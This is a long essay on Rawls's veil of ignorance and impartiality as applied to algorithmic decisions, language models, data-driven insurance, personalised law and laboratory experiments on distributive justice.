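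Rawls thought the parties should use maximin instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered this rational when people have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, when they can live with the guaranteed minimum and care relatively little about getting more, and when every alternative includes an outcome they could not accept. He later said that the lack of probabilities mattered least. In the example, much depends on what the incomes buy. If 25 covers food and rent and 10 does not, maximin makes sense. If 10 already provides a comfortable life, choosing policy B means giving up a good deal for little benefit. Records of rents and prices would help show what each income buys, but somebody still has to judge which hardships are unacceptable.

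Harsanyi replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. The encyclopedia gives an example that Rawls himself used, in which one lottery ticket pays either nothing or *n*, and another pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 1,000, maximin requires choosing the second ticket, which guarantees a thousandth but never pays more than 1. Rawls's defenders accept that this is a foolish way to make most choices. They say that choosing a society's basic structure is different because the choice governs everything that follows and cannot be made again, so even someone who enjoys gambling has reason to insure against the worst. This argument is convincing when the risk is slavery or the loss of religious freedom, but weaker when the choice is about a housing rule or a tax rate, which the next council can change.

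Harsanyi also complained that Rawls's theory would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who was fairly well off, healthy or talented. Under maximin, a policy that paid 11, 12 and 12 would beat policy A, although the better-off groups would lose 38 and 48 so that the poorest could gain 1. Rawls thought such choices would not arise in actual economies. A committee comparing five tax schedules may never face one, but a computer searching millions of schedules for the highest minimum might, so Harsanyi's complaint is more pressing if a machine does the search.

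Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi were modelling different moral ideals. Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity between separate people, whereas Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an impersonal concern for the sum of everyone's welfare. On this reading, decision theory alone cannot settle their disagreement, and a programmer who assigns each of three groups a probability of one third has chosen Harsanyi's ideal over Rawls's.

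A learning system could estimate how people value extra income from how much insurance they buy. That would not by itself settle the choice between square roots and logarithms, because insurance purchases reflect how people trade risks within their own lives. Rawls objected to using the same trade-off between people, where one person bears the loss and someone else enjoys the gain.

Before a computer can rank A and B, someone has to supply the inputs that Kasy described: the options, the people who count, a measure of how well off they are, and the weights. Someone also has to decide whether to use probabilities, which Harsanyi and Rawls disputed. The size of the groups can change the ranking too. If the poorest group is 10% of the population and the others 45% each, the logarithmic formula switches to A, while maximin still favours B. Data can supply the group sizes and help to predict the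 incomes. The rest are moral choices that a council would face too, but they come before the calculation, so a machine that only calculates has not made them.

### Combining everyone's rankings

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable demands. The method must accept any combination of individual rankings and produce a complete, consistent ranking for the group. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. The group's order for any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No one person's preferences may always decide the result. A city that tried to avoid choosing a formula by having a machine combine all its residents' rankings would therefore have to give up at least one of these demands.

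Majority voting can fail to produce a winner even when every voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose three councillors rank three housing rules: greatest risk, longest wait and children first. One ranks them in that order. Another ranks longest wait above children first and children first above greatest risk. The third ranks children first above greatest risk and greatest risk above longest wait. Greatest risk then beats longest wait, longest wait beats children first, and children first beats greatest risk, each by two votes to one, so every rule loses to another.

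The theorem applies to the method of combining rankings, whoever or whatever carries it out, so asking every resident instead of three councillors, or using a faster computer, would not avoid it. No amount of data about what people want would therefore yield a fair collective ranking without a further choice of values. In *Justice After Identity*, which applies Rawls's veil to language models, Neuman (2026) adds that even a successful combination of preferences would not make the result just, since a large majority can support a discriminatory policy.

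But the theorem doesn't rule out the formulas in the table, because they use more than rankings. If each group in the three-place example ranked the two policies by its own income, the rankings would show that two groups preferred A and one preferred B, but not that the poorest group had only 10 under A. A sum of logarithms uses the incomes themselves and can rank any number of policies consistently without a dictator. To do this, it compares one person's gains with another's losses, which the methods covered by Arrow's theorem can't do, and somebody has to justify that comparison.

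Arrow's problem can also disappear when people's rankings have a common pattern. If residents disagree only about how high a benefit should be, and each likes an amount less the further it is from his or her favourite, majority voting gives a consistent answer. The problem disappears altogether behind Rawls's veil because the parties all rank the options in the same way, which is why he could speak of one person selected at random. But the veil removes people's differences before they choose, so it is of limited help to a city whose residents still have them. Human committees face the same limits as machines under Arrow's theorem, so the theorem gives no reason to favour people over machines.

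### Discussion among the people affected

Arrow took people's rankings as fixed, but people often change their minds when they hear one another. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas built his account of justification, called discourse ethics, around this kind of discussion. On his view, a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as participants in a practical discussion. In a 1995 exchange with Rawls, he objected that the original position lets a theorist work out alone what citizens ought to work out together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that participants in Habermas's discussion could debate and design their own conceptions of justice, whereas Rawls's parties choose from a list of existing ones.

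A machine reasoning behind the veil would be open to Habermas's complaint, since it would replace the discussion with one reasoner. Some information would be lost. For example, a tenant might explain in a discussion that she never applied for help because the form needed her landlord's signature, but records of applicants would not include her. Better data could partly solve this problem. But people in a discussion can also reject someone else's description of what they need, or refuse a proposal until they hear a reason they accept, and a prediction that they would have agreed does not give them that power.

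The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related objection to Rawls, that only actual agreements can bind people. Rawlsians answer that the thought experiment only draws out what people's existing convictions imply. If so, a machine might draw out those implications well, perhaps better than a philosopher, but the people concerned would still have to say whether the convictions were theirs.

Human institutions also struggle to meet Habermas's standard. No discussion could include everyone a housing rule will affect, because some of them are children or have not yet moved to the city, and his own test is whether people *could* accept a rule under good conditions. Most councils decide after hearing from a few dozen people. His objection is strong against a machine that announces a final rule, but much weaker against one that submits a proposal for public discussion, where residents can change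 or reject it.

### Hiding facts from people and machines

Defenders of the machine can argue that it may be better at ignoring information than any participant in a discussion. A rich person who tries to reason from behind the veil still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, connect Rawls's veil with research on deliberate ignorance, the choice not to find out something one could know. After German reunification, over 2 million people applied to see the files the East German state had kept on them, but probably most of those with files did not. Some, including the novelist Günter Grass, did not want to learn who had informed on them, partly because the knowledge would prejudice them against someone who might have acted under threat.

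Institutions also impose ignorance. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen, which Hertwig and colleagues credit with bringing in more women, and American courts generally keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury that decides guilt. These methods stop people from learning a fact, since people can't forget one on request. Developers can simply leave names, photographs, sex and ethnicity out of the data they give a computer. Hertwig and colleagues describe a medical system in which removing gendered language from clinical notes reduced gender bias without reducing accuracy.

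However, other data often reveal the facts that developers leave out. DeDeo takes his title, *Wrong side of the tracks*, from an American euphemism. In many towns, the seemingly harmless fact of which side of a railway line someone lives on also indicates race or class. Postcodes and vocabulary can do the same. So can physical fitness, because fit students are more likely to have grown up near a playground. Hertwig and colleagues describe a widely used health-care system that was not given patients' race, yet gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill White patients. It used past medical costs as a proxy for illness, and unequal access to care had reduced spending on Black patients.

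A system can find such clues even when no one suspects they exist. Hertwig and colleagues also report on image-reading systems that learned to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays at three American sites. The systems had detected a metal token that technicians placed on patients differently at each site. Pneumonia was more common at some sites, so recognising the site helped to predict the disease.

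DeDeo shows how to remove these associations from a system's predictions. Suppose a system predicts that 60% of one group of students and 40% of another will graduate, and the groups are the same size, so the overall rate is 50%. His method multiplies the first group's probabilities of graduating by 50/60 and the second group's by 50/40, and adjusts the probabilities of dropping out to match. Both groups then have a predicted graduation rate of 50%, and of all the corrections that achieve this, his loses the least information. But the method requires each student's group as an input, so a system that was blind to race could not use it.

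Blinding can even hurt the group it is meant to protect. Women are less likely than men to reoffend, even after allowing for age, criminal history and drug use, so a risk score that ignores sex tends to overestimate their risk. According to research that Hertwig and colleagues cite, including sex would let courts detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety. Similarly, DeDeo points out that a scholarship committee needs to know a student's race if it wants to give extra credit to those who have probably faced racial discrimination. He adds that whether to equalise outcomes between groups at all is a matter for public debate, as it was when California and Michigan banned the use of race in college admissions.

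These cases concern decisions about individuals, whereas Rawls's parties choose general rules. The parties don't know their own race or sex, but they know that races and sexes exist and can ask how a rule would affect people of each. A blinded algorithm, by contrast, has no race or sex of its own, and its designers withhold those of the applicants. Withholding such information may prevent some prejudice when rules are applied, but it could be harmful when they are set, because a system without data on who is disabled cannot detect that a work requirement would leave disabled people without an income.

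Hertwig and colleagues recommend simple systems that people can inspect, surveys of which facts the public thinks a decision should ignore, and tests of how a system denied those facts behaves once it is in use. They also suggest using computers to hide such facts from human decision-makers, which looks more promising for rule-setting. A city could show councillors how each housing rule would affect every kind of household, with the neighbourhoods unlabelled, so that they could not easily favour their own voters. Councillors who knew the city well might still guess which neighbourhood was which, as reviewers sometimes guess who wrote an anonymous paper.

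### A view from everywhere

Neuman proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that a language model could reach impartiality without a veil. Rawls tried to make people impartial by hiding their identities from them, whereas a model accumulates descriptions of many identities. Its training text includes the arguments of landlords and tenants, employers and workers, believers and atheists, but it does not live as any of them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called the detached standpoint a "view from nowhere", and Neuman calls the model's standpoint a "view from everywhere".

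The idea answers some of Rawls's critics. A person who tries to forget her race may also forget what racism does to people, but a model can still draw on the testimony in its training text. However, Rawls's parties don't know what people in their society currently want, whereas a model is trained on a great deal of information about this and lacks only a place of its own in that society. That makes it more like the utilitarian observer Rawls rejected than like one of his parties.

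Suppose a language model's answer to the three-place example favours policy B on the grounds that B protects the poorest. Neuman gives four explanations for such impartial-looking answers. The model might be reasoning as Rawls's parties would, ignoring irrelevant identities and giving priority to basic liberties and the worst-off. It might be producing a statistical compromise between the positions in its training text. It might be repeating the outlook of educated, English-speaking professionals, who write a disproportionate share of that text. Or its developers might have rewarded it, in later training, for discussing fairness, inclusion and the avoidance of harm. All four could produce nearly identical paragraphs, so the model's stated reasons do not show which explanation is correct.

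He therefore proposes tests that vary the situation and compare the choices. Researchers would ask a model to choose with no assigned identity, then as a rich or poor person, an employer or a worker, and finally without knowing which position it will occupy. In some versions it would have an equal chance of being anyone, and in others the chances would follow the size of each group. Group size matters because, as the three-place example showed, shrinking the poorest group can change the answer under logarithms but not under maximin. If a model's stated rule was to protect the worst-off, but it switched policies when that group shrank, its choices would not match the rule.

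Other tests would replace familiar groups with invented ones, which Neuman names the Orins, Belans and Taves, and give each a size, an income and a level of health. If the model treats the Orins differently from a real minority in identical circumstances, it is responding to the label. Researchers could also describe a society in which a historically dominant group has become the poorest, and check whether the model helps the people who are now worst off or those it has learned to associate with disadvantage. They could also compare a model before and after its later training. If the concern for the poorest appeared only afterwards, the developers' choices would be the most likely source.

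The abstract of *Justice After Identity* announces data comparing people with models at different stages of training, but the draft describes the tests without giving results. The tests are good, though a model trained on thousands of discussions of Rawls may recognise the veil in any wording and give the textbook answer. Varying the numbers, as in the three-place example, would guard against this better than varying the names.

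Some earlier findings suggest that models would not pass easily. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2022 work on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. An impartial adviser should give the pensioner and the mother of two the same ranking of housing rules. But that work tested much older models, and a model can change its justification without changing its recommendation. Neuman also cites a 2023 comparison with opinion surveys, in which models' answers matched the views of some demographic groups better than others. "Everywhere" is therefore an exaggeration. Wealthy and literate people produce more of the text, and outsiders often write the descriptions of marginal groups.

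Developers could add more testimony from under-represented groups, but they would then have to decide how much each voice should count. They could weight voices by population, vulnerability or past exclusion, and they would have to decide whether authoritarian or hateful views should get any weight. Neuman accepts that there is no neutral answer. This choice resembles the one between square roots and logarithms, except that in a language model the weight given to each voice is spread over billions of numbers and nobody can read it directly.

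He concludes that models should advise and experiment, but that their recommendations cannot make a policy legitimate. Models could help compare how a rule looks from different positions and identify whose view is missing. But he calls it "technocratic ventriloquism" when a government asks a model what poor tenants think instead of asking the tenants. He and Habermas largely agree on this.

Neuman also warns that models may not always lack personal interests. A chatbot gains nothing from either policy, but an AI agent with a permanent role and goals in an organisation could become an interested party. A benefits agency might give an agent the goal of reducing spending, then ask it to recommend an eligibility rule. To make that agent impartial, the veil would have to hide whether it will be a claimant or the system that processes the claims.

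## How detailed personal data changes support for general rules

People know their own age, job and state of health, but most have not known whether they will fall seriously ill, lose their work or live to ninety. In *Big Data and the Welfare State*, the political scientists Iversen and Rehm (2021) argue that this ignorance helped to build public insurance, because people who could not foresee their own bad luck were willing to share the cost of everyone's. Borrowing Rawls's image of a veil of ignorance, they claim that the data revolution "has raised the veil", because people can now better predict whether they will gain or lose from public schemes.

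### One premium for a hundred people

Suppose 100 people each face a possible loss of 1,000 next year. Half of them have a 2% risk and half have a 10% risk. On average, one person in the first half and five in the second will suffer the loss, so an insurer needs 6,000 to pay the claims, ignoring its running costs. A single premium for everyone would be 60. Separate premiums would be 20 for the low-risk half and 100 for the high-risk half.

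If nobody knows which half she is in, each person's best estimate of her own risk is 6%, and 60 is a fair price for cover. With separate premiums, she would have an even chance of paying 20 or 100, which also averages 60. Anyone who dislikes gambling would rather pay a certain 60, so all 100 people have a reason to vote for the shared premium.

Then a cheap test tells everyone which half they are in, and they can show the result to an insurer. Total claims are still 6,000. But each low-risk person would now save 40 by leaving the shared premium, and each high-risk person would pay 40 more if the low-risk people left. A vote on keeping the shared premium therefore ends in a tie. If the two groups were unequal in size, the larger one would win.

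| Low-risk people | High-risk people | Shared premium | Low-risk person's gain from splitting | High-risk person's loss | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 68 | 48 | 32 | Keep the shared premium |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 40 | Tie |
| 60 | 40 | 52 | 32 | 48 | Split |
| 80 | 20 | 36 | 16 | 64 | Split |

The majority in favour of splitting is largest when its members gain least and the minority loses most. Health risks may roughly fit this pattern. Iversen and Rehm (2021), in *The Data Revolution and the Transformation of Social Protection*, note that 5% of the population accounted for about half of American healthcare spending in 2009, though much of that was spent on elderly people, and most voters expect to grow old.

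In the same chapter's formula for partial information, a person's estimate of her own risk is α times what the evidence about her suggests, plus (1−α) times the average risk, where α runs from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete information). When α is 0.5, the low-risk half think their risk is 4% and the high-risk half think theirs is 8%. Suppose a low-risk person will pay up to 15 more than her expected loss for the security of insurance. She stays in the pool at a premium of 60 until α passes 0.375, when her estimate falls below 4.5% and she leaves. Better information may therefore have no visible effect on a pool for years and then break it up suddenly.

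Low-risk people can leave even if they cannot prove their risk to an insurer. They go uninsured, and the premium for those who remain rises to 100. Economists call this adverse selection and usually use it to explain why private markets provide too little insurance. A state can prevent it by making everybody pay.

### Solidarity or prices matched to risk

In a 2025 post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Lisa Herzog imagines a patient who phones her health insurer about a major dental operation. A chatbot replies that her "dental health behavior" scores 6 out of 10, so she must pay a large sum herself. Herzog uses the philosopher Martin O'Neill's distinction between mutual and solidaristic insurance. In mutual insurance, people contribute according to the risk they bring to the pool, as with the premiums of 20 and 100. In solidaristic insurance, contributions do not depend on individual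 risk, as with the premium of 60.

A reasonable argument for mutual pricing is that insured people may take less care, leaving careful members to pay for careless ones. A discount for gentle braking rewards something that drivers control. Herzog accepts that people who choose avoidable risks, and can afford it, might pay more, but she doubts that the data can reliably separate choice from circumstance. An insurer might infer from card payments that a customer prefers junk food, even though no shop in the customer's neighbourhood sells anything fresh.

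Her larger worry is that insurers and governments will slide into mutual pricing simply because they can, without anyone asking which risks people ought to share. This seems more serious than her warning about junk food errors, because better data would reduce those errors but make mutual pricing easier to adopt.

She also thinks the same data could have the opposite effect. It can show how much of a person's risk comes from genes, upbringing and schooling, which makes it harder for healthy people to believe they have earned their low premiums. She leaves open which effect will be stronger. In the example, each low-risk voter still saves 40 by ignoring this point, so the outcome depends largely on how many of them vote on principle. Rawls's own argument still holds when people know their test results, because his parties' ignorance was imaginary. A woman who knows her risk is 2% can still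 ask what she would have chosen without knowing it, though she no longer has a selfish reason to choose the same thing.

### What has happened so far

Iversen and Rehm's theory begins with the mutual aid societies that workers ran before the welfare state. These societies could not reliably tell good risks from bad ones, and when they offered broader or more generous cover, many of their most valued members left. Democratic states succeeded where these societies failed because they could force low-risk people to join. Better-off groups who knew their risks were low opposed this, but most people were uncertain enough about their own risks to support it. The theory predicts that information will reverse this process. People who learn that their risk is low will want to spend less on public schemes, and insurers who can verify that risk will offer them alternative cover.

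There is plenty of evidence that insurers use better information when they get it. Car insurers price policies by how customers brake and corner, and the American firm John Hancock has based life insurance premiums partly on data from activity trackers. To test the theory, Iversen and Rehm compared the size of life insurance markets in 22 rich countries between the early 1980s and 2013, using 486 yearly observations. Because they could not see what insurers knew about their customers, they used years of life lost to disease before age 70 as a proxy for good diagnosis. Early treatment depends on accurate tests. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of information raised life insurance premiums as a share of GDP by about 4.5 percent in the first year and 8 percent in the long run. The effect was much stronger in countries where right-wing parties often governed.

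They call these results suggestive and do not claim to have identified a cause. The proxy is also weak, because early deaths fall for many reasons, including rising wealth, and wealthier people may buy more life insurance anyway. States had never provided much life insurance, so the growth of this market took hardly anyone out of a public pool. The evidence supports the claim about insurers better than the claim about voters.

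Unemployment insurance gives more direct evidence about public schemes. According to *Labor Market Risks* (2022), a later chapter of their book, education, occupation and location increasingly predict Germans' risks at work, and opinion on unemployment policy has become more polarised over the same period. Many other things also changed, so one trend may not have caused the other. In Sweden, unions run separate unemployment funds for different occupations. The gaps between these funds widened dramatically when the government made each one bear more of its own costs, much as the insurance example would suggest. Legislation later narrowed the gaps, so a country that has begun to split its risk pool can reverse the change.

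Iversen and Rehm themselves give several reasons why public insurance may survive. People who buy private cover usually have to go on paying taxes for the public scheme, so they pay twice. Young people will not pay for today's elderly unless they trust that someone will pay for them in turn, and private firms cannot make that promise convincingly. A recession puts many people out of work at once, which could bankrupt a private insurer. In practice, much of the shift has been to private cover that supplements the public scheme. In Denmark, which has 5.8 million people, nearly 2.2 million private-sector employees have such cover through work.

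Herzog also cites a reviewer of the book who found its prediction hard to reconcile with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US law that extended health coverage and stopped insurers from charging sick people more. Information seems to make solidarity more contested, but parties and laws still strongly influence the outcome.

Insurers may come to know more about people's risks than the people do. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2020) models an insurer that uses machine learning to infer part of a customer's risk that she can't see herself. In the insurance example, the 100 people would then still be behind the veil, and all of them might vote for the shared premium, while a company sent offers of 25 to the low-risk half.

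### Laws fitted to each person

Governments could use the same kind of prediction to replace general rules. In *Personalized Law* (2021), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat propose that the law treat people differently according to data about each of them. For example, it could require more care from drivers who pose more danger, instead of holding every driver to the standard of a reasonable person.

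The legal scholars Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, oppose personalised law in general but explain its attractions well. A single blood alcohol limit is too lax for drivers impaired by a small drink and too strict for those it barely affects. A ban on driving while "unduly dangerous" would fit the purpose of the law perfectly, but drivers would be subject to the judgement of whichever officer stopped them. A computer that monitored each person's driving could in principle be both precise and accurate, and tell the driver before she set off whether she could legally drive. Personalisation could even increase freedom where the only way to restrain a few people had been a ban on everybody.

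Personalised law extends easily to social policy. A state pension age of 67 gives a healthy professor perhaps twenty good years of retirement and a builder with damaged lungs very few. If the state set each person's pension age from predictions of health, both could expect the same number of good years. This is the strongest argument for personalised rules, because the uniform rule treats the two men equally only by age. Someone would still have to decide that equal years of healthy retirement was the right aim, and that decision would bind everybody. Under personalised law, policymakers would therefore set the formula that determines each person's threshold instead of setting one threshold for all.

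Endicott and Yeung object that the law's purpose is to let people order their own lives, not to satisfy their preferences. Porat and Lior Strahilevitz had suggested using data to predict how someone who died without a will would have wanted to leave her property. Endicott and Yeung reply that a will has force because its author made it. If a computer sent your uncle a gift that it correctly predicted you would want him to have, he would have no reason to thank you. They extend the idea to a machine that registers two people as married because it predicts they will be happy.

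Endicott and Yeung argue that the state must be able to give reasons for its decisions and answer for them. In their view, a system that predicted a tribunal's rulings perfectly would still not be judging, because it would not have weighed the two sides' arguments. Ben-Shahar and Porat compare personalised safety standards to personalised medicine. Endicott and Yeung answer that a doctor's purpose is to treat one patient, while the law serves a whole community and often needs uniformity to do so. A maturity test based on personal data might select competent voters more accurately than a voting age does, but it would rank the community's adult members by their judgement, and a voting age expresses the community's refusal to do that.

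They accept some tailored rules, including those based on computer assessment of driving ability and alcohol impairment. They also accept traffic lights that adjust to traffic, since nobody needs a reasoned public decision about which lane goes first. Their argument is strongest for wills, marriages and votes, where the person's own act is what matters. It is weaker for a pension age, which is not something a pensioner does. A parliament could debate and publish a formula for personal pension ages, and officials could explain how it applied to the builder. Their claim about tribunals concerned systems that match patterns in old cases, so it may apply less to language models, which can respond to each side's arguments.

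Uniform rules also make it easier for the people they harm to campaign together. If parliament raises the pension age to 69, millions of people suffer the same loss at the same time. If a formula instead quietly adds two years to some people's personal pension ages, each of them has an individual grievance, and few will know who else has one.

### The veil of uncertainty

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why self-interested people might agree on general rules. A citizen voting on this year's budget can see what she will get. If she is choosing a rule that will govern decades of budgets, she cannot tell whether it will help or hurt her, so she has reason to choose one that would treat her tolerably whatever her position turns out to be. Buchanan later called this a "veil of uncertainty". Unlike Rawls's parties, the people behind this veil know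 who they are today. They are uncertain about their future, and that uncertainty grows the longer the rule will last and the more generally it applies.

In the insurance example, suppose that each year one person in ten moves from each half to the other, as people fall ill or recover. Someone who starts in the low-risk half would save 40 in the first year by leaving the shared pool. Over 30 years, though, her separate premiums would average about 53 a year, so leaving would save her only about 7 a year, and she would pay 100 in some years. Many people would give up 7 a year to avoid that. A low-risk voter might therefore support the shared pool if the rule lasted 30 years, even if she would vote to split it for a single year.

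Suppose a genetic test shows that her risk will stay at 2% for life. She saves 40 every year, so making the rule permanent no longer gives her a reason to support it. Forecasts for the coming year weaken agreement much less than lifetime forecasts do. Personalised law removes the other source of uncertainty, because people can know what they will receive when a rule is fitted to each of them from the start.

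Prediction is still far from removing the veil completely. Nobody can predict which industries will exist in 2050, whether a voter's grandchildren will be healthy or where the next pandemic will start. In a comment on Herzog's post, Chris Bertram recalled Robert Goodin and Julian Le Grand's argument that the welfare state expanded after the Second World War because nobody could assess the risks of wartime or insure against them privately. Another reader, Megan Blomfield, wondered whether data would weaken long-term agreement by making rules easier to update. Herzog thought this likely for commercial systems but doubted it for public insurance, because democratic legislation is slow.

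### Forbidding the use of data

A state can't restore the veil by protecting people's privacy if they can volunteer their results. Low-risk people will disclose theirs to get the premium of 20, and insurers will assume the worst of anyone who doesn't. If ten low-risk people refuse on principle, they share a pool with the 50 high-risk people and pay about 87 each. Iversen and Rehm point out that the people with the next-lowest risk then face pressure to disclose.

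A stronger law forbids insurers to use the information even when customers offer it. The American Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or refuse cover, though it does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. The House of Representatives passed it by 414 votes to 1 and the Senate by 95 to 0, when few Americans knew much about their own genetic risks. Buchanan and Tullock would have expected such wide support under that uncertainty, although members may simply have thought genetic discrimination unfair. The vote also suggests that legislators should settle such rules early, before most voters learn whether they would gain or lose from them.

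By itself, a ban on using data can make things worse. If insurers must charge everyone 60 but nobody has to buy, the low-risk half, who would pay at most 35 each, go without insurance. The premium then rises to 100, which is what the high-risk half would have paid without the ban. A ban also has to deal with other data that can reveal what insurers are forbidden to use.

Combining the ban with compulsory membership restores the premium of 60 but not the unanimous vote, because 50 people still know that they are paying 40 too much and can elect someone who promises to let them leave. To restore their ignorance, the state would have to keep them from learning their own risks. But people have other reasons to want that knowledge. A DNA test can identify hereditary amyloidosis, which often kills through heart or kidney failure, long before symptoms appear. Patients who find out early can begin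 treatment in time to live longer.

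## Experiments behind a veil: people and language models

A state can't make people forget what they know about their own risks, but an experimenter can pay them according to a draw that hasn't happened yet. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) used such draws to find out what people choose behind a veil of ignorance. Rawls and Harsanyi had reached different answers by reasoning alone. Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that whether people would agree, and on what, was a factual question that had to be tested with real groups. Other researchers have since asked people behind a veil to choose a rule for an AI system, or have used language models in place of people.

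### Four principles and a bag of slips

Each group consisted of five students, who began by reading a booklet about four principles for distributing income. One makes the lowest income as high as possible, a simplified version of Rawls's difference principle. Another makes the average income as high as possible, which stands in for Harsanyi's view. The other two are compromises. A floor constraint raises the average as far as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and a range constraint does so while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest. Anyone who chose a compromise had to name the amount. The booklet applied the principles to four possible societies, with these yearly incomes in thousands of dollars:

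| Income class | Society 1 | Society 2 | Society 3 | Society 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32 | 28 | 31 | 21 |
| Medium high | 27 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Medium | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Medium low | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

Society 4 has the highest minimum. The averages depend on how many people are in each class. If the classes make up 5%, 10%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the population, from the top down, the averages for Societies 1 to 4 are 20.75, 19.15, 19.85 and 18.05, so Society 1 has the highest average. A range limit of 15 rules out Societies 1 and 3 and leads to Society 2. A floor of 14 leads to Society 3.

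But a floor of 12 selects Society 1, as Harsanyi's principle does, and a floor of 15 selects Society 4, as Rawls's does. So the floor constraint can lead to either philosopher's choice, depending on where the floor is set. One participant remarked that a floor set too high was "kind of like maximizing the floor".

After a test of their understanding, the students practised alone. In each of four rounds they picked a principle and drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned them to an income class and listed what they would have earned under the other principles. They were paid $1 for every $10,000 of income.

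Then the group had to choose one principle together. Members could add their own principles to the options. In North America they could talk for as long as any of them wanted, about 25 minutes on average. They voted by secret ballot, and only a unanimous vote counted. If they agreed, the experimenters paid them from an income distribution that fitted their principle, again placing each member in a class at random. If they didn't, the experimenters picked any distribution at random, so the group lost only its say over the pattern of payments.

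It matters how much the students knew about their chances, because Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about whether to use probabilities. In the practice rounds, the students saw the average income of each society, which gives some clue to the size of the classes. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), which later repeated the experiment with language models, gives the class odds used in the calculation above, but describes them as known to the students in one place and unknown in another. In the group round, however, Frohlich and Oppenheimer say that the students knew neither how many income distributions there were nor what was in them, so they could not have calculated an expected payment. This was closer to Rawls's conditions than to Harsanyi's.

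### What the groups chose

In the basic version of the experiment, 23 of 34 groups in Canada, Poland and the United States chose a floor constraint. Two chose a range constraint, one the highest average and one the highest minimum, which is Rawls's principle. The other seven, all in Poland, reached no agreement, but the experimenters there had mistakenly asked for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first deadlock. Across all versions, 81 groups settled on a principle: 63 chose a floor constraint, ten the highest average, seven a range constraint and one the highest minimum.

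Both philosophers' answers therefore did badly as predictions about students in a laboratory. The transcripts help explain why. Most groups worried about people falling below a decent minimum, both for those people's sake and because poverty might lead to crime. They also worried that a high floor would discourage work and take too much from people who had earned their money. In one exchange, a student said "a civilized society should be able to carry at least 10 percent" of its members, and another offered to carry 2 percent. One student replied, "You're feeling lucky in other words," when another proposed the widest spread of incomes so that at least one of them would do really well.

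Frohlich and Oppenheimer draw a moral conclusion from these results because they think a principle that wins unanimous support under impartial conditions has a claim to be just. They therefore checked whether the students had simply voted according to their backgrounds. Background explained only about 3% of the variation in the students' initial support for a floor constraint, and the Polish and North American groups favoured the same principle despite many differences in attitudes. This is reasonable evidence that the choice did not depend on one narrow kind of student, though all were at university. But the votes alone can't show that the principle is just, as Hume's point about "is" and "ought" implies.

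The groups also agreed much less than the headline figure suggests, because they set very different floors. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American sites, close to the $10,000 that the book treats as a hypothetical poverty line. In Poland it was about $19,700. Individual groups chose floors ranging from $2,000 to $24,000. In the booklet's example, all four societies meet a floor of $11,000, so the one with the highest average income is selected, but none could provide a floor of $19,700. Nearly everyone can support some minimum, so a city council that agreed on a floor constraint would still have to do most of its arguing, over how high to set it.

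Two groups in Maryland used a formula to tie their floor to the average income instead of naming an amount, so the minimum would rise as their society grew richer. The booklet had not suggested this, which makes it a small example of people writing a rule rather than picking one from a list.

### Insurance or fairness

Behind a veil, "10% of people will be poor" and "you have a 10% chance of being poor" describe the same prospect. *Biases in choices about fairness* (2015) makes this point about percentages in general. So a student who votes for a floor might want to be fair to others or just want insurance. The transcripts contain both motives. One student doubted that their skills would earn anything in the experiment, and wanted a system that sent everybody home "with something more than we came in with".

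Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tested whether the wording affected the choice. In one version, they credited each student with $40 and described the payments as deductions from it, although the final amounts were the same. They expected the prospect of losses to make students concentrate on the worst outcome. Instead, 5 of the 16 groups given this version with ordinary stakes chose the highest average, which none of the North American groups had chosen in the basic version. In another version, they removed every mention of justice from the booklet, and 2 of 6 groups chose the highest average. The numbers are small, and the floor constraint was still the most common choice in both versions. But a choice based purely on impartial reasoning shouldn't depend on whether the same money is described as a gain or a loss.

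### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) compared people behind a veil with people who knew their own position, which makes the veil's effect easier to see. One of the researchers was Gabriel, who had earlier suggested using the veil to choose principles for AI. The team recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a test on the instructions.

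Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. The four fields had different numbers of trees, so some members were bound to do better than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the best fields. Participants in the control condition knew their own field before choosing, while the rest chose first and found out afterwards. The other three group members were computer programs, but only participants in the fourth study knew this.

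The veil made people more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst-off. In the second and third studies, which were large and preregistered, the odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high behind the veil. If half of the people who knew their fields had chosen it, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% did so behind the veil. The first study was much smaller, and its odds ratio of 9.3 had a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. In the third study, people moved a figure around a field in a video game instead of reading a description of the harvest, so the effect does not depend on reading about the task.

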